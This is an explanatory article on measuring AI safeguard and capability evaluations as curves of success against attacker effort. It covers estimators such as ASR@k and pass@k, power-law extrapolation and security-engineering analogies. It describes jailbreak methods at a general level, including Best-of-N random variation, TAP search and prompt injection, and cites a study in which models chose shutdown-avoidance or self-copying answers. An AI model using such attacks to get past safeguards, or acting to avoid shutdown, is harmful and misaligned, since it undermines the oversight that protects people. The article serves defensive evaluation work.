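# Reporting AI safety evaluations as curves over effort instead of single numbers

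## What does a single safety score leave out?

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model could do serious harm or help a person do it. Most testers report one figure, such as harmful answers to 5% of requests or success on 40% of hacking tasks. That figure depends on how hard they tried. A tester who tries each request a hundred times will usually get harmful answers to more of them than one who tries each request once, and extra money, computing power or expert time can also raise the figure. Some researchers have therefore begun to report a curve that shows the success rate at each level of effort, up to the most they used.

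### Safeguards and dangerous capabilities

Some evaluations test a model's safeguards, the measures meant to stop it from giving harmful help. The most common are training the model to refuse harmful requests and filtering both what users send and what the model replies. In these evaluations, people pose as attackers and try to get harmful answers. A technique that gets past the safeguards is a jailbreak, and it is universal if it works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied more than 30 leading systems. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, its staff had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested.

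Other evaluations test dangerous capability, meaning whether the model could do a harmful task at all if nothing held it back. For hacking, AISI uses cyber ranges, which are networks of computers that imitate a target. The model has to find a series of short text snippets called "flags", exploiting weaknesses in the network to reach each one. In late 2025 AISI reported low success rates on the second and third of the nine flags in one range. A year later, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest range AISI had built.

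A low score on a capability test may mean that the model lacks the ability, or only that nobody has yet worked hard enough on elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do through prompting, tools, repeated runs or further training. AISI's staff once spent two weeks on elicitation experiments for a single hacking agent, changing its tools, standing instructions and architecture but not the underlying model.

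The two kinds of test can give very different results for one model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply to use Mythos. The two would score the same on a test of underlying capability but differently on a test of safeguards.

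Developers use the results of both capability tests and safeguard tests in a safety framework, a published policy on which test results require which safeguards or a halt. Capability tests show whether a model needs safeguards, and safeguard tests show whether its safeguards are good enough. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues wrote *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) as developers' models were starting to need safeguards. OpenAI had reported that its models were close to its threshold for high risk, and Anthropic had activated a stricter tier of safeguards, called ASL-3, for its latest release. Once a model has a dangerous capability, much of the argument for releasing it depends on how hard its safeguards are to evade.

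### How testers arrive at one figure

Testers begin with a list of targets: harmful requests in a safeguard test, or tasks in a capability test. An attempt is one try at one target. A judge, who may be a person or a program, decides whether each attempt succeeded. Testers keep trying until they succeed or use up the budget, the amount of effort the test allows. The usual summary of a safeguard test is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which the attack obtained a harmful answer.

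The standard attack success rate (ASR) scores each request as one if the attack succeeded and zero if it failed, then averages the scores. As *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out, a success counts as one whether it took a single query or the entire budget. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) imagines an attacker who wants an article defaming a public figure and tries to get it from two models. The first model writes it at once, but the second gives in only on the tenth try. With a budget of ten attempts, both have an ASR of 100%, although the attacker needed ten times as many attempts against the second model.

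A single score can take some account of effort. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* gives a formula that discounts each successful attack according to the number of extra queries it took. But a low score can then mean either that few attacks succeeded or that many succeeded only after a lot of extra queries, and a reader who sees only the score cannot tell which.

A safety score can change greatly with the attacker's effort, as figures for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 show. In tests without specific attempts at evasion, the model's safeguards blocked 100% of offensive hacking tasks, SC Media reported. Anthropic also ran an automated attacker that had 400 turns and could go back whenever the safeguards blocked it. It succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The tests may have differed in other ways, and Anthropic described the tasks as mostly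 simple. Still, someone who saw only the test without evasion would have put Fable 5's failure rate at zero.

### The effort curve

An effort curve records when each success came. For every target, the testers note the effort they had spent on it when the judge first recorded a success. The curve *S*(*b*) is then the share of targets on which success has occurred by budget *b*:

*S*(*b*) = (number of targets on which success took effort *b* or less) ÷ (number of targets)

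The budget can be measured in attempts, money, computing or hours of expert work. It can apply to each target separately or to the whole list, and a curve is hard to interpret unless the testers state which. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts the calls to the model on each harmful request. Clymer and colleagues instead propose a curve for one member of a red team, a group that developers pay to attack their safeguards. It plots the total time that person spends against the number of requests they get fulfilled. Counting total time suits universal jailbreaks, where finding the technique takes nearly all the work and each further request takes little.

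An effort curve drawn from a single record of attempts can never fall, because any harmful answer an attacker got for $10 is also among those obtainable for $100. He et al. define a request as broken at a given budget if the judge recorded a success on any call up to that point, even if the model refused on later calls. If testers instead run separate experiments at $10 and $100, chance alone can make the $100 result lower.

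Once the judge marks an attack as successful, it counts as a success at every later point on the curve, even if the judge was wrong. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) warn in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that each additional attempt gives the judge another chance to mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one. Part of a curve's rise may therefore be error, and they recommend checking apparent successes by hand.

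There are three main ways to read the curve. One is to take its height at a fixed budget, such as the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded after 100 attempts. When the budget is *k* attempts, this is called ASR@k. An ordinary ASR is the same measurement, though reports often omit the budget. Capability testers use a similar measure, pass@k, which is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds. The height is an estimate and can be imprecise. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes on 150 requests are compatible with a true rate from about 42% to 58%.

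We can also choose a success rate, say 50%, and read off the smallest budget at which the curve reaches it. Ehghaghi and colleagues measure this budget in computing operations, and FAR.AI, a research organisation, measures it in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) reported what an attacker would have to pay to jailbreak four models reliably. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks within the budget tested. The results for those last two models are censored, meaning that the test stopped before the attacks succeeded, so the cost is known only to exceed the budget.

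A single score also leaves out the curve's steepness, which shows how much an attacker gains from more effort. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. In one setting without safeguards, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. A tester who stopped at one attempt could not have known how much worse the result would get. If the curve is still climbing when testing stops, an attacker who puts in more effort will probably do better than the tester did. A flat stretch is more reassuring, though a new technique could start the curve rising again.

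To see how the readings can conflict, suppose testers attack two models with the same list of harmful requests and spend up to $10,000 on each request.

| Reading | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests on which the model fails at $10 | 5% | 1% |
| Requests on which the model fails at $10,000 | 8% | 60% |
| Cost to reach a 50% success rate | more than $10,000 | between $10 and $10,000 |
| Average rise for each tenfold increase in budget | 1 percentage point | about 20 percentage points |

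A tester who reports at $10 will call Model B safer, and a tester who reports at $10,000 will call Model A safer. Both are right, because Model B is better protected against people who give up after spending a few dollars but much worse protected against a group that can spend thousands of dollars on each request.

B's failure rate overtakes A's somewhere between the two budgets, but the table does not show where. If both curves rose evenly with every tenfold increase in spending, they would cross at about $16, and B would have the lower failure rate only against attacks that cost less than that. But B's rate could just as well stay at 1% until $5,000 and then jump. Someone choosing between the models would want to know which is the case, and finding out requires measurements at budgets in between.

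### The case for curves, and the case against

The argument for reporting curves rests on three claims about real models and real attackers.

A safety score measured at a single budget hides differences in how much effort it takes to break a system. If every system breaks eventually, a test of whether a system can be broken gives the same result for all of them. AISI, for example, found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in both of two systems released six months apart. The earlier test took 10 minutes of an expert's time and a publicly known weakness, while the later one took more than seven hours and a new technique. Ehghaghi and colleagues compare such differences to the work factor in security engineering, the effort needed to defeat a protection, and argue that defenders should aim to make attacks take more resources than realistic attackers have. Beyer and colleagues criticize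 most papers on attacks for reporting only one setting on the trade-off between computing and success, usually the one with the highest ASR their resources allow. *MT-JailBench* (2026), which compares attacks that unfold over several turns of conversation, concludes that for some methods the ASR partly measures how much searching the attacker was allowed to do.

Rankings can reverse as the budget grows. He and colleagues ran two automated attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, using 200 harmful requests. TAP uses a second language model to search for a prompt that works, while Best-of-N keeps trying random variations of the request. After five calls to the model, TAP had succeeded on 60.5% of the requests and Best-of-N on 43.5%. After 100 calls, Best-of-N led with 96.0% to TAP's 91.5%. This reversal between attacks on one model makes a reversal between models, like the one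 in the invented example, more plausible, but it is not evidence that real models reverse rank in the same way.

Attackers differ in how much money and time they have, and Clymer and colleagues base their method of estimating risk on this. They define a novice attacker as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and they assume that novices vary in how long they will try before giving up. A developer can then combine the curve with an estimate of how many attackers would persist for how long. A single score cannot support that calculation because it describes the outcome at only one level of persistence. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* also recommends that developers state what their safeguards have to prevent and which attackers they have in mind. Providers cap usage and suspend suspicious accounts, which can stop even a rich attacker. This is partly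 why He and colleagues measure effort in calls to the model, though other researchers prefer to measure computation.

Testers could act on these claims without measuring every point of a curve. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, recommends reporting results at attempt budgets chosen before the test begins. Three or four such budgets would be enough to show a reversal as large as the one between Models A and B.

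The case against curves is that a single figure at an agreed budget is easier to produce and to turn into a rule, while whole curves are difficult to compare systematically, as Ehghaghi and colleagues concede. A curve also describes only the attacks that the testers thought to try, so its extra detail can lead readers to overestimate how much is known about what a real attacker would achieve.

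## How does the chance of a failure grow with repeated attempts?

Attempts are the easiest kind of effort to treat mathematically. Suppose that each attempt at a harmful request has the same chance *p* of getting a harmful answer, whatever happened on earlier attempts. The chance that *k* attempts all fail is then (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p* is 1%, meaning the model refuses a request 99 times out of 100 on average, the attacker has about a 10% chance of success within ten attempts, 63% within 100 and nearly 100% within 1,000.

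An effort curve, however, covers a list of requests, and some are much harder to break than others. Testers also have to estimate the curve from a limited record of attempts, and they often want to know what would happen at budgets too large to test.

### Estimating pass@k from a record of attempts

The measure pass@k comes from research on code generation. Kulal and colleagues (2019) had a model write *k* programs for each problem and counted the problem as solved if any of them passed a set of tests. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) adopted the measure in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which tested Codex, an OpenAI model, on 164 programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one program per problem and 70.2% with 100 per problem.

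Writing exactly *k* programs per problem gives a noisy estimate, because each problem contributes only a yes or a no. Chen and colleagues instead generated a larger number *n* for each problem (200 in their case) and counted the number *c* that were correct. Now imagine picking *k* of those *n* programs at random. There are C(*n*, *k*) ways to do so, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) of them contain only failures. The chance of picking at least one success is therefore

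1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

If the record has fewer than *k* failures, any *k* attempts chosen from it must include a success, so the result is 1. Averaging the results over all the problems gives pass@k for the whole list, and the same calculation on harmful requests gives ASR@k.

This estimator is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average if testers repeated the whole test many times. Any particular set of *k* attempts has a (1 − *p*)^*k* chance of containing only failures, and the formula averages over all sets of that size in the record.

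Using *c*/*n* as the estimate of *p* in the first formula gives 1 − (1 − *c*/*n*)^*k*, which is too low on average. Chen and colleagues point out that this amounts to drawing from the record with replacement, so the same failed attempt can be drawn several times. For a request with a true success rate of 1% per attempt and a record of 200 attempts, the estimated chance of success within 100 attempts is about 55% on average, while the true figure is 63%. The gap shrinks as the record grows but persists even when *n* is more than five times *k*. Two teams could therefore report different ASRs for the same model and attack only because one recorded more attempts.

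The best settings for an attack can also depend on the budget. One such setting is temperature, which controls how much a language model's answers vary between runs. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100, since variety helps when only one attempt has to succeed. A curve measured at one temperature may be too low at budgets where another temperature would have worked better.

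### Why the average rate does not fix the curve

If the requests on a list have different success rates *p*, ASR@k is the average of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* over the list. Suppose the ASR on a single attempt is 1%. If every request has a rate of 1%, ASR@100 is 63%. If one request in 100 always succeeds and the others never do, ASR@100 is still 1%. Any other list with the same average gives a value between those two. The more the successes are concentrated in a few requests, the less the attacker gains from trying again, because a second success on the same request adds nothing to the ASR.

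*Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested two defences on Gemma-2-9B, a small open model. SAGE, which has the model judge each request before answering it, stopped 99.8% of individual attempts. LlamaGuard, a separate filter, stopped 95.6%, so it failed about twenty times as often per attempt. Yet after 100 attempts on each of 100 requests, the attack had succeeded at least once on 12 requests under SAGE and 10 under LlamaGuard. Roughly 440 attempts got past LlamaGuard, but all on the same ten requests, while the 20 or so that got past SAGE were spread over twelve. The difference between 12 and 10 is too small to rank the defences, but SAGE's lower per-attempt failure rate gave no visible extra protection against an attacker who tried each request 100 times.

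### How a spread of rates produces a power law

In December 2024, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, ran the Best-of-N attack with up to 10,000 random variations of each of 159 harmful requests. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ASR was 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000. For many models the curve came close to the formula

−log(ASR@k) = *a* × *k*^(−*b*)

where *a* and *b* are constants that differ between models. This is a power law: every tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the left-hand side by the same factor. When ASR is high, the left-hand side is nearly equal to the share of requests that the attack has not yet broken, so that share shrinks by a constant factor too. Using only the first 1,000 attempts, Hughes and colleagues predicted the ASR of text attacks at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. For models whose final ASR was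 high, the predictions were consistently too low.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, noted that this result is odd, because the chance that all attempts at a single request fail shrinks exponentially, much faster than a power law. They checked the data from Best-of-N and from a similar study of mathematics problems, and found that each request or problem followed the exponential formula and only the average over the list followed a power law.

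How quickly the share of unbroken requests falls depends on how many requests have a very low success rate per attempt. After *k* attempts, an attacker has probably broken most requests whose rate is well above 1/*k* and few whose rate is well below it, so the unbroken share is roughly the share of requests with rates below 1/*k*. If the share with rates below any small value *x* is proportional to *x*^*b*, the unbroken share is proportional to *k*^(−*b*).

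In an invented list of requests, half have a 10% chance of being broken on each attempt, a quarter have a 1% chance, an eighth have a 0.1% chance, and so on. The attack leaves about 65% of requests unbroken after ten attempts, 33% after 100 and 16% after 1,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves the unbroken share, because the attacker has already broken most of the easier requests and is left with a smaller, harder group.

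Schaeffer and colleagues also proved that the converse holds under mild conditions: a power law in the average can arise only from a spread of this kind. This explains an exception in the Best-of-N data. Against Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, ASR rose faster than any power law. The attack succeeded on every request within the budget, so there was no group of very resistant requests to slow the rise.

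### Predicting large budgets from small ones

The estimator of Chen and colleagues works only up to the number of attempts on record. Going further requires an assumption about how rates vary across requests. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible distribution between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The parameter α matters more here, and a small α means that many requests have rates very close to zero.

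Their method, SABER, starts from the average of (1 − *p*)^*k* over this distribution. The exact result is

1 − ASR@k = Γ(α + β) Γ(β + *k*) ÷ [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + *k*)]

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of factorials to numbers that are not whole. For large *k* the right-hand side is close to a constant times *k*^(−α), which is a power law again. Dividing the law at one budget by the law at another removes the constant. Testers who have measured ASR after *n* attempts can then predict it after *k*:

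ASR@k ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (*n*/*k*)^α

Feng and colleagues call this the anchored estimator because it starts from a measured point. To find α, they choose the values of α and β that make the recorded numbers of successes most likely. This method allows for the possibility that a request with no recorded successes still has a success rate above zero. For example, a request with a success rate of 0.1% has a 90% chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts.

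Suppose ASR@100 is 40% and α is 0.3. Going from 100 attempts to 1,000 multiplies the unbroken share by (1/10)^0.3, or almost exactly one half. That share falls from 60% to 30%, so ASR@1,000 is about 70%. However, testers never know α exactly, and a small error in it can change the result a great deal.

| α | Predicted ASR@1,000 | Attempts needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 62% | about 25 million |
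| 0.3 | 70% | about 400,000 |
| 0.4 | 76% | about 50,000 |

The predicted height of the curve changes by 14 points across these values, while the predicted number of attempts needed to reach 95% changes by a factor of 500. Someone who wants to report the cost of reaching a given success rate should be much more cautious about extrapolating than someone who reports ASR at a fixed budget. (Feng and colleagues write at one point that a small α makes risk grow rapidly, but their formula implies the opposite.)

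The test of SABER used 159 requests with three attacks, two models and two automated judges, making 12 combinations. Each request was attempted 10,000 times to find the true ASR@1,000, which SABER then predicted from 100 of those attempts. Its average error was 1.66 percentage points. The shortcut of putting *c*/*n* into the formula had an average error of 12.04 points, mainly because it assumes that a request with no successes in the first 100 attempts will never succeed. SABER's largest error was about six points, when it predicted 82.5% and the true figure was 88.6%.

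From 200 attempts, Feng and colleagues predicted that three attacks would need 466, 382 and 197 attempts to reach a 95% success rate, and the actual numbers were 484, 320 and 223. This was a fairly easy test of the inverse prediction, because those budgets are close to the 200 attempts already on record. The results are therefore weak evidence that predictions in the hundreds of thousands would be accurate.

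The fitted α also explains why rankings change with the budget. ADV-LLM is an attack that uses a trained model to write additions to the request. On a single attempt against GPT-4.1-mini, it did better than random changes to the text. By 15 attempts the random changes had overtaken it, and after 1,000 they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM. The fitted α was 0.37 for the random changes and 0.16 for ADV-LLM. This reversal was between two attacks on one model, like the one He and colleagues found.

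The Beta distribution is convenient but does not always fit. It passed a statistical test in nine of the 12 combinations. It also implies that every request eventually breaks. Feng and colleagues describe a variant in which some requests never break, so the curve levels off below 100%. But 100 attempts are too few to distinguish a request that never breaks from one that breaks once in 10,000 attempts, and predictions for very large budgets depend on that difference.

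Testers can improve their predictions by choosing carefully how to divide attempts among requests. In simulations with a fixed total of 10,000 attempts, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely by making about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) recommends that testers with a fixed list of requests concentrate on those that have proved hardest to break, because knowing whether an easy request has a rate of 25% or 75% hardly affects the curve at 1,000 attempts. However, the paper showed a clear benefit only on synthetic data.

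### Does the power law hold?

Kazdan and colleagues also criticise fitting a straight line to the early part of a curve on logarithmic axes and extending it. The points all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. More seriously, the early slope may not last. If a small group of requests is far more resistant than the rest, its effect is invisible at first but dominates later, so the curve rises more slowly than the extended line.

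Other researchers have argued that real curves bend the opposite way. In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) found that the share of requests still unbroken followed a power law when there was no attack or only a weak one. Under strong attacks on weaker models, that share began to fall exponentially. They argue that a strong attack gives even the most resistant request some minimum chance of being broken on each attempt. Once the number of attempts is well above one divided by that minimum, no remaining requests are resistant enough to slow the decline.

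Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both the power law and this account of its breakdown. In Biroli's model, the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve, which leaves fewer extremely resistant requests than a Beta distribution does. The exponent then rises with the number of attempts instead of staying fixed. In Biroli's measurements, it went from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts. Biroli attributes the exponential stretch to the length of the list. Any finite list has a hardest request, and once the attack has broken nearly all the others, the curve follows that request's own exponential. When Biroli analysed longer lists, the exponential stretch began later, as this explanation predicts.

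Biroli fitted the model on 100 variations of each request and predicted the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000 attempts. On two small Qwen models, the estimates were off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with about 1.7 and 2 for the Beta distribution. The fitted model also beat the Beta distribution when Biroli switched to a stricter judge. But on one of the Qwen models, the two methods were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, by which point fewer than one request in 1,000 was still unbroken, so the difference in ASR was negligible. Biroli also collected 300 answers to each variation, or 30,000 per request, which is more than the 10,000 attempts being predicted. The result therefore supports the theory of how rates are spread, but it does not show that testers can make such predictions with fewer answers than direct measurement would need.

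If the exponent rises, a prediction that holds it fixed will be too low at large budgets. Hughes and colleagues and Feng and colleagues both reported errors that tended to be in this direction. Underestimates are more dangerous for a developer than overestimates because they make the model look safer than it is. Predictions for budgets ten times larger than those measured have done well in tests on several models, but predictions for budgets 1,000 times larger depend heavily on the assumed spread of rates.

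### When attempts are not separate attempts

All these formulas assume that each attempt is an independent random sample. Zhang and colleagues found that one of their own tests violated this assumption. They had recorded 100 attempts per request, but the attack sent the same text each time, and they had set the model's temperature to zero with a fixed random seed. The 100 answers were in effect one attempt repeated, apart from small differences caused by how the computer grouped its calculations. Each answer looked normal, and the estimator still produced a number, but that number did not measure what an attacker could achieve with 100 independent attempts. They raised the temperature to 1 and reran the whole experiment.

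As a check, they now recommend dividing the number of distinct answers to each request by the number of attempts. In their corrected tests, the typical value was between 0.97 and 1. A low value is a warning, but it does not always mean that something went wrong, because a filter that blocks a request may send the same refusal every time.

Nearly identical attempts make a curve too flat. When Hughes and colleagues repeated unaltered requests 500 times at temperature zero, the attack success rate barely rose. An attacker who varied the wording would have done much better, so a flat curve is reassuring only if the testers varied their attempts.

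Attempts can also depend on one another. An attacker who learns from each refusal and rewrites the request may have a better chance on the tenth attempt than on the first, while an account ban can end the series early. Kazdan and colleagues exclude adaptive attacks from their method. Testers can still plot when each success came, but they cannot shuffle the attempts to estimate other points on the curve, or reliably extend it with a formula that assumes fixed success rates.

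### When the attempts are ordinary use

A model in public use receives an enormous number of different queries, many of them only once. The developer may want to know whether any of them will set off a dangerous behaviour, even if nobody is trying to cause it. If *m* queries have rates *p*₁ to *p*ₘ, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₘ)

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance of at least one failure across many queries the aggregate risk. Unlike in repeated attacks on a fixed list, the average failure rate is enough to calculate it. If users' queries are random draws from a population with average rate *q*, the aggregate risk for *m* queries is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*m*, however much the rate varies between queries. But a few rare queries may account for most of the average, and a small test will probably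 miss them. Suppose one query in 10,000 triggers the failure half the time and the others never do. A test with 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing no such query. Among 100,000 queries from users, the chance of at least one failure is over 99%.

Jones and colleagues try to predict these rare queries from the riskiest ones in the test. They estimate each query's rate, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability that the model gives a particular harmful output. They then use the ten highest rates to estimate how quickly the highest rate climbs as the number of queries grows. Under their assumptions, the negative logarithm of the rate exceeded by only one query in *m* follows a power law in *m*, so they can fit a line to the top ten and extend it.

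In one set of tests, researchers asked for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 queries to predict the highest success rate among 90,000, and 86% of the predictions were within a factor of ten of the true rate. That accuracy is enough to distinguish a rate of one in a million from one in 100, but not 3% from 20%. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, but predictions were also accurate in smaller tests that counted a wider range of harmful answers.

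The method also applies when there is no attacker. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions of the kind a company might give a model that assists its sales staff or patients. They asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere, and predicted the highest probability of a bad choice that any of the instructions would produce. The average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it was 0.14 on questions where no instructions in the small test had made the bad choice the more likely one, the cases where a developer most needs a forecast. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may also be a poor guide to what it does when it can act freely.

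In all these tests, the small and large samples came from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users' requests change or attackers adapt to the model. They suggest that developers draw test queries from past use and keep updating the forecast after release. This would help with gradual changes but less with a new kind of attack.

### When every attempt has to succeed

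Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, which suits an attacker who needs only one harmful answer and can recognise it. Chen and colleagues had an improved version of Codex write 100 programs for each problem. At least one program passed the tests on 77.5% of the problems, but the program to which the model assigned the highest probability passed on only 44.5%. A novice who cannot tell working instructions from faulty ones may be closer to the second case, and pass@k would then overstate the danger.

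Some properties have to hold every time. The chance that all *k* attempts succeed is *p*^*k*, and the same counting argument as before gives the unbiased estimate C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*). An agent that completes a task without damaging anything 90% of the time is almost certain to do so at least once in ten runs, but has only a 35% chance of doing so in all ten. The second figure is the relevant one for a company that runs the agent every day.

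A safeguard succeeds only if every attack fails. If a model resists each attempt on a request 99% of the time, it has a 37% chance of resisting 100 in a row, which leaves the attacker a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers can go wrong by requiring the attacker to succeed every time. Zhang and colleagues mention a 2026 study by Monteuuis, Chen and Petit that counts a prompt as jailbroken only if all *k* evaluations agree. This is a reasonable way to find dependable jailbreaks, but the resulting rate can only fall as *k* grows, even though more attempts can only raise a persistent attacker's chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

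## How does security engineering rate protection by the work needed to defeat it?

To use an effort curve, a developer needs to know which levels of effort matter. Security engineers have long dealt with this by comparing the work an attack takes with the resources likely attackers have. In 1975, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described this as the work factor principle, which they credited to analysts of physical security.

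Their example was a four-letter password, which has 26^4 = 456,976 possibilities. Someone typing one guess every five seconds at a terminal would need almost four weeks to try them all, so the password is adequate against that attacker. It is nearly useless against a computer testing a million guesses a second, which would try them all in less than half a second.

Saltzer and Schroeder warned that the principle applies only imperfectly to computers. Attackers can't defeat many protections by working through a list of possibilities. They have to find an indirect route, such as waiting for the hardware to fail or searching for a mistake in the software, and how long that will take is very hard to estimate. Cryptographers, password researchers, safe testers and the laboratories that certify IT products have each found a different way around this difficulty.

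### Concrete security in cryptography

Cryptographers try to limit what any attacker could achieve, including attackers using methods nobody has thought of yet. In concrete security, a scheme is (*t*, ε)-secure if every attacker running for time *t* succeeds with probability at most ε. Each running time has its own ε, so a full description of a scheme's security is a curve of ε against *t*.

The simplest curve comes from guessing a secret key. A 128-bit key is a random string of 128 ones and zeros, so there are 2^128 possible keys. An attacker who tests *t* different keys finds the right one with probability

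*t* ÷ 2^128

A machine that tested a trillion keys a second for a year would have a chance of about one in ten billion billion.

Cryptographers usually summarize such a curve with a single number, the bits of security, which is the base-2 logarithm of *t*/ε. For key guessing, the chance of success is proportional to the work done, so *t*/ε equals 2^128 at every running time. A reader can therefore rebuild the whole curve from the single figure of 128 bits.

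Some cryptographic attacks break that condition. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and an attacker may want two files with the same fingerprint. Each new file could match any earlier one, so the chance of a match grows with the square of the number of files. For 128-bit fingerprints, the chance after *t* files is roughly *t*²/2^129 until it becomes large. An attacker who tries a million files faces about 109 bits of security, while one who tries 2^64 files faces only about 65. Quoting the lowest figure is cautious, but it greatly overstates the danger from attackers who can try far fewer files.

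The claim about "every attacker" also needs support. Mathematicians can prove that nothing beats guessing against an idealised cipher, but nobody has such a proof for the ciphers people use. Cryptographers rely instead on many years of failed public attacks, or on proofs that anyone who broke the scheme quickly could also quickly solve a mathematical problem that has resisted experts for decades. Either is much stronger support than a record of the attacks one team tried.

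### Password guessing curves

People choose their own passwords, and many choose the same ones, so an attacker's success rate does not grow in proportion to the number of guesses. *The science of guessing* (Bonneau, 2012) analysed the passwords of almost 70 million Yahoo users. The collection software scrambled each password with a secret value that no longer existed when the analysis began, so Bonneau could count how many people shared a password without learning what it was.

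The best guesser in this setting tries the most common password on every account, then the second most common, and so on. Bonneau measured this guesser's success in two ways, which match the main ways to read an effort curve. The first is the share of accounts broken within a given number of guesses, which corresponds to ASR@k. The second is the smallest number of guesses per account that breaks a given share, which corresponds to the effort needed to reach a given success rate. Either measure can be converted into bits by finding the length of random key that would have given the same result.

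| Guesses per account | Accounts broken | Random key of equal strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 6.5 bits |
| 10 | 1.8% | 9.1 bits |
| about 55,000 | 25% | 17.7 bits |
| about 2.1 million | 50% | 22.0 bits |
| about 106 million | 75% | 27.1 bits |

The last two rows depend on a statistical model of rare passwords, because 42.5% of the passwords in the data appeared only once.

An online attacker has to guess through the login page, and many websites block further guesses after a few failures. Bonneau used ten guesses as the benchmark for this attack and gave 10 bits as a rule of thumb for password strength against it. An offline attacker has stolen the website's file of scrambled passwords and is limited only by time and computing power. The rule of thumb is 20 bits against an offline attacker who wants to break half the accounts. Neither figure can replace the other. Someone who knew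 only that breaking half the accounts takes 22 bits of work would expect ten guesses to break about two accounts in a million, but ten guesses actually break nearly two in a hundred.

Averages can be even more misleading. In a leak of 32 million passwords from the gaming site RockYou, a little over twenty people seem to have used random 128-bit strings. These accounts push the average number of guesses needed to break an account above 2^106, although an attacker could break half the accounts with fewer than a million guesses on each. The average effort needed to jailbreak a list of requests would be misleading in the same way if a few of the requests were almost impossible to jailbreak.

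In Bonneau's data, which of two groups of users had the stronger passwords depends on how many guesses the attacker can make. This is a real example of the reversal between the invented Models A and B. Ten guesses per account broke about 1.2% of the accounts of users who preferred German and 2.6% of those who preferred Chinese. But breaking half the accounts is estimated, using the statistical model, to take roughly five times as much guessing for the Chinese group.

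Before this study, researchers mostly measured password strength by running cracking programs, and the results depended heavily on who ran them. Bonneau describes how Dell'Amico and colleagues attacked a set of passwords that the security expert Bruce Schneier had studied three years earlier. They were about a hundred times more efficient because they chose a better word list. Bonneau avoided this problem by calculating the best order of guesses from the passwords' frequencies.

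### Safes and certified products

Companies that test safes hire people to break into them and time the attempts, because they cannot calculate the best attack. The American testing company UL's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011, reaffirmed February 2020) classifies safes by the attacks they withstand. Liberty Safe's *What do safe ratings mean* explains the codes. A TL-15 safe withstands 15 minutes of attack with tools on its door or front face, and a TL-30 safe withstands 30. TRTL means that the testers also use cutting torches, and "X6" means that they attack all six sides. Safes in the top class, TXTL-60X6, withstand 60 minutes of attack that also includes explosives.

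These are minutes of net working time. According to Dean Safe's *Truth about TL ratings*, the clock runs only while the testers are using a tool on the safe, and it stops if they replace a broken drill bit. A real burglary would therefore usually take longer than the rating, provided the burglars had no better tools or skills than the testers. The permitted tools include carbide drills, abrasive cutting wheels and power saws.

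A TL-15 rating is a censored result, since the testers might have got in after 16 minutes or 60. It also doesn't cover the back and sides of the safe. A shopkeeper whose guards arrive ten minutes after the alarm can still use the rating, because it specifies the time, the tools and the part attacked.

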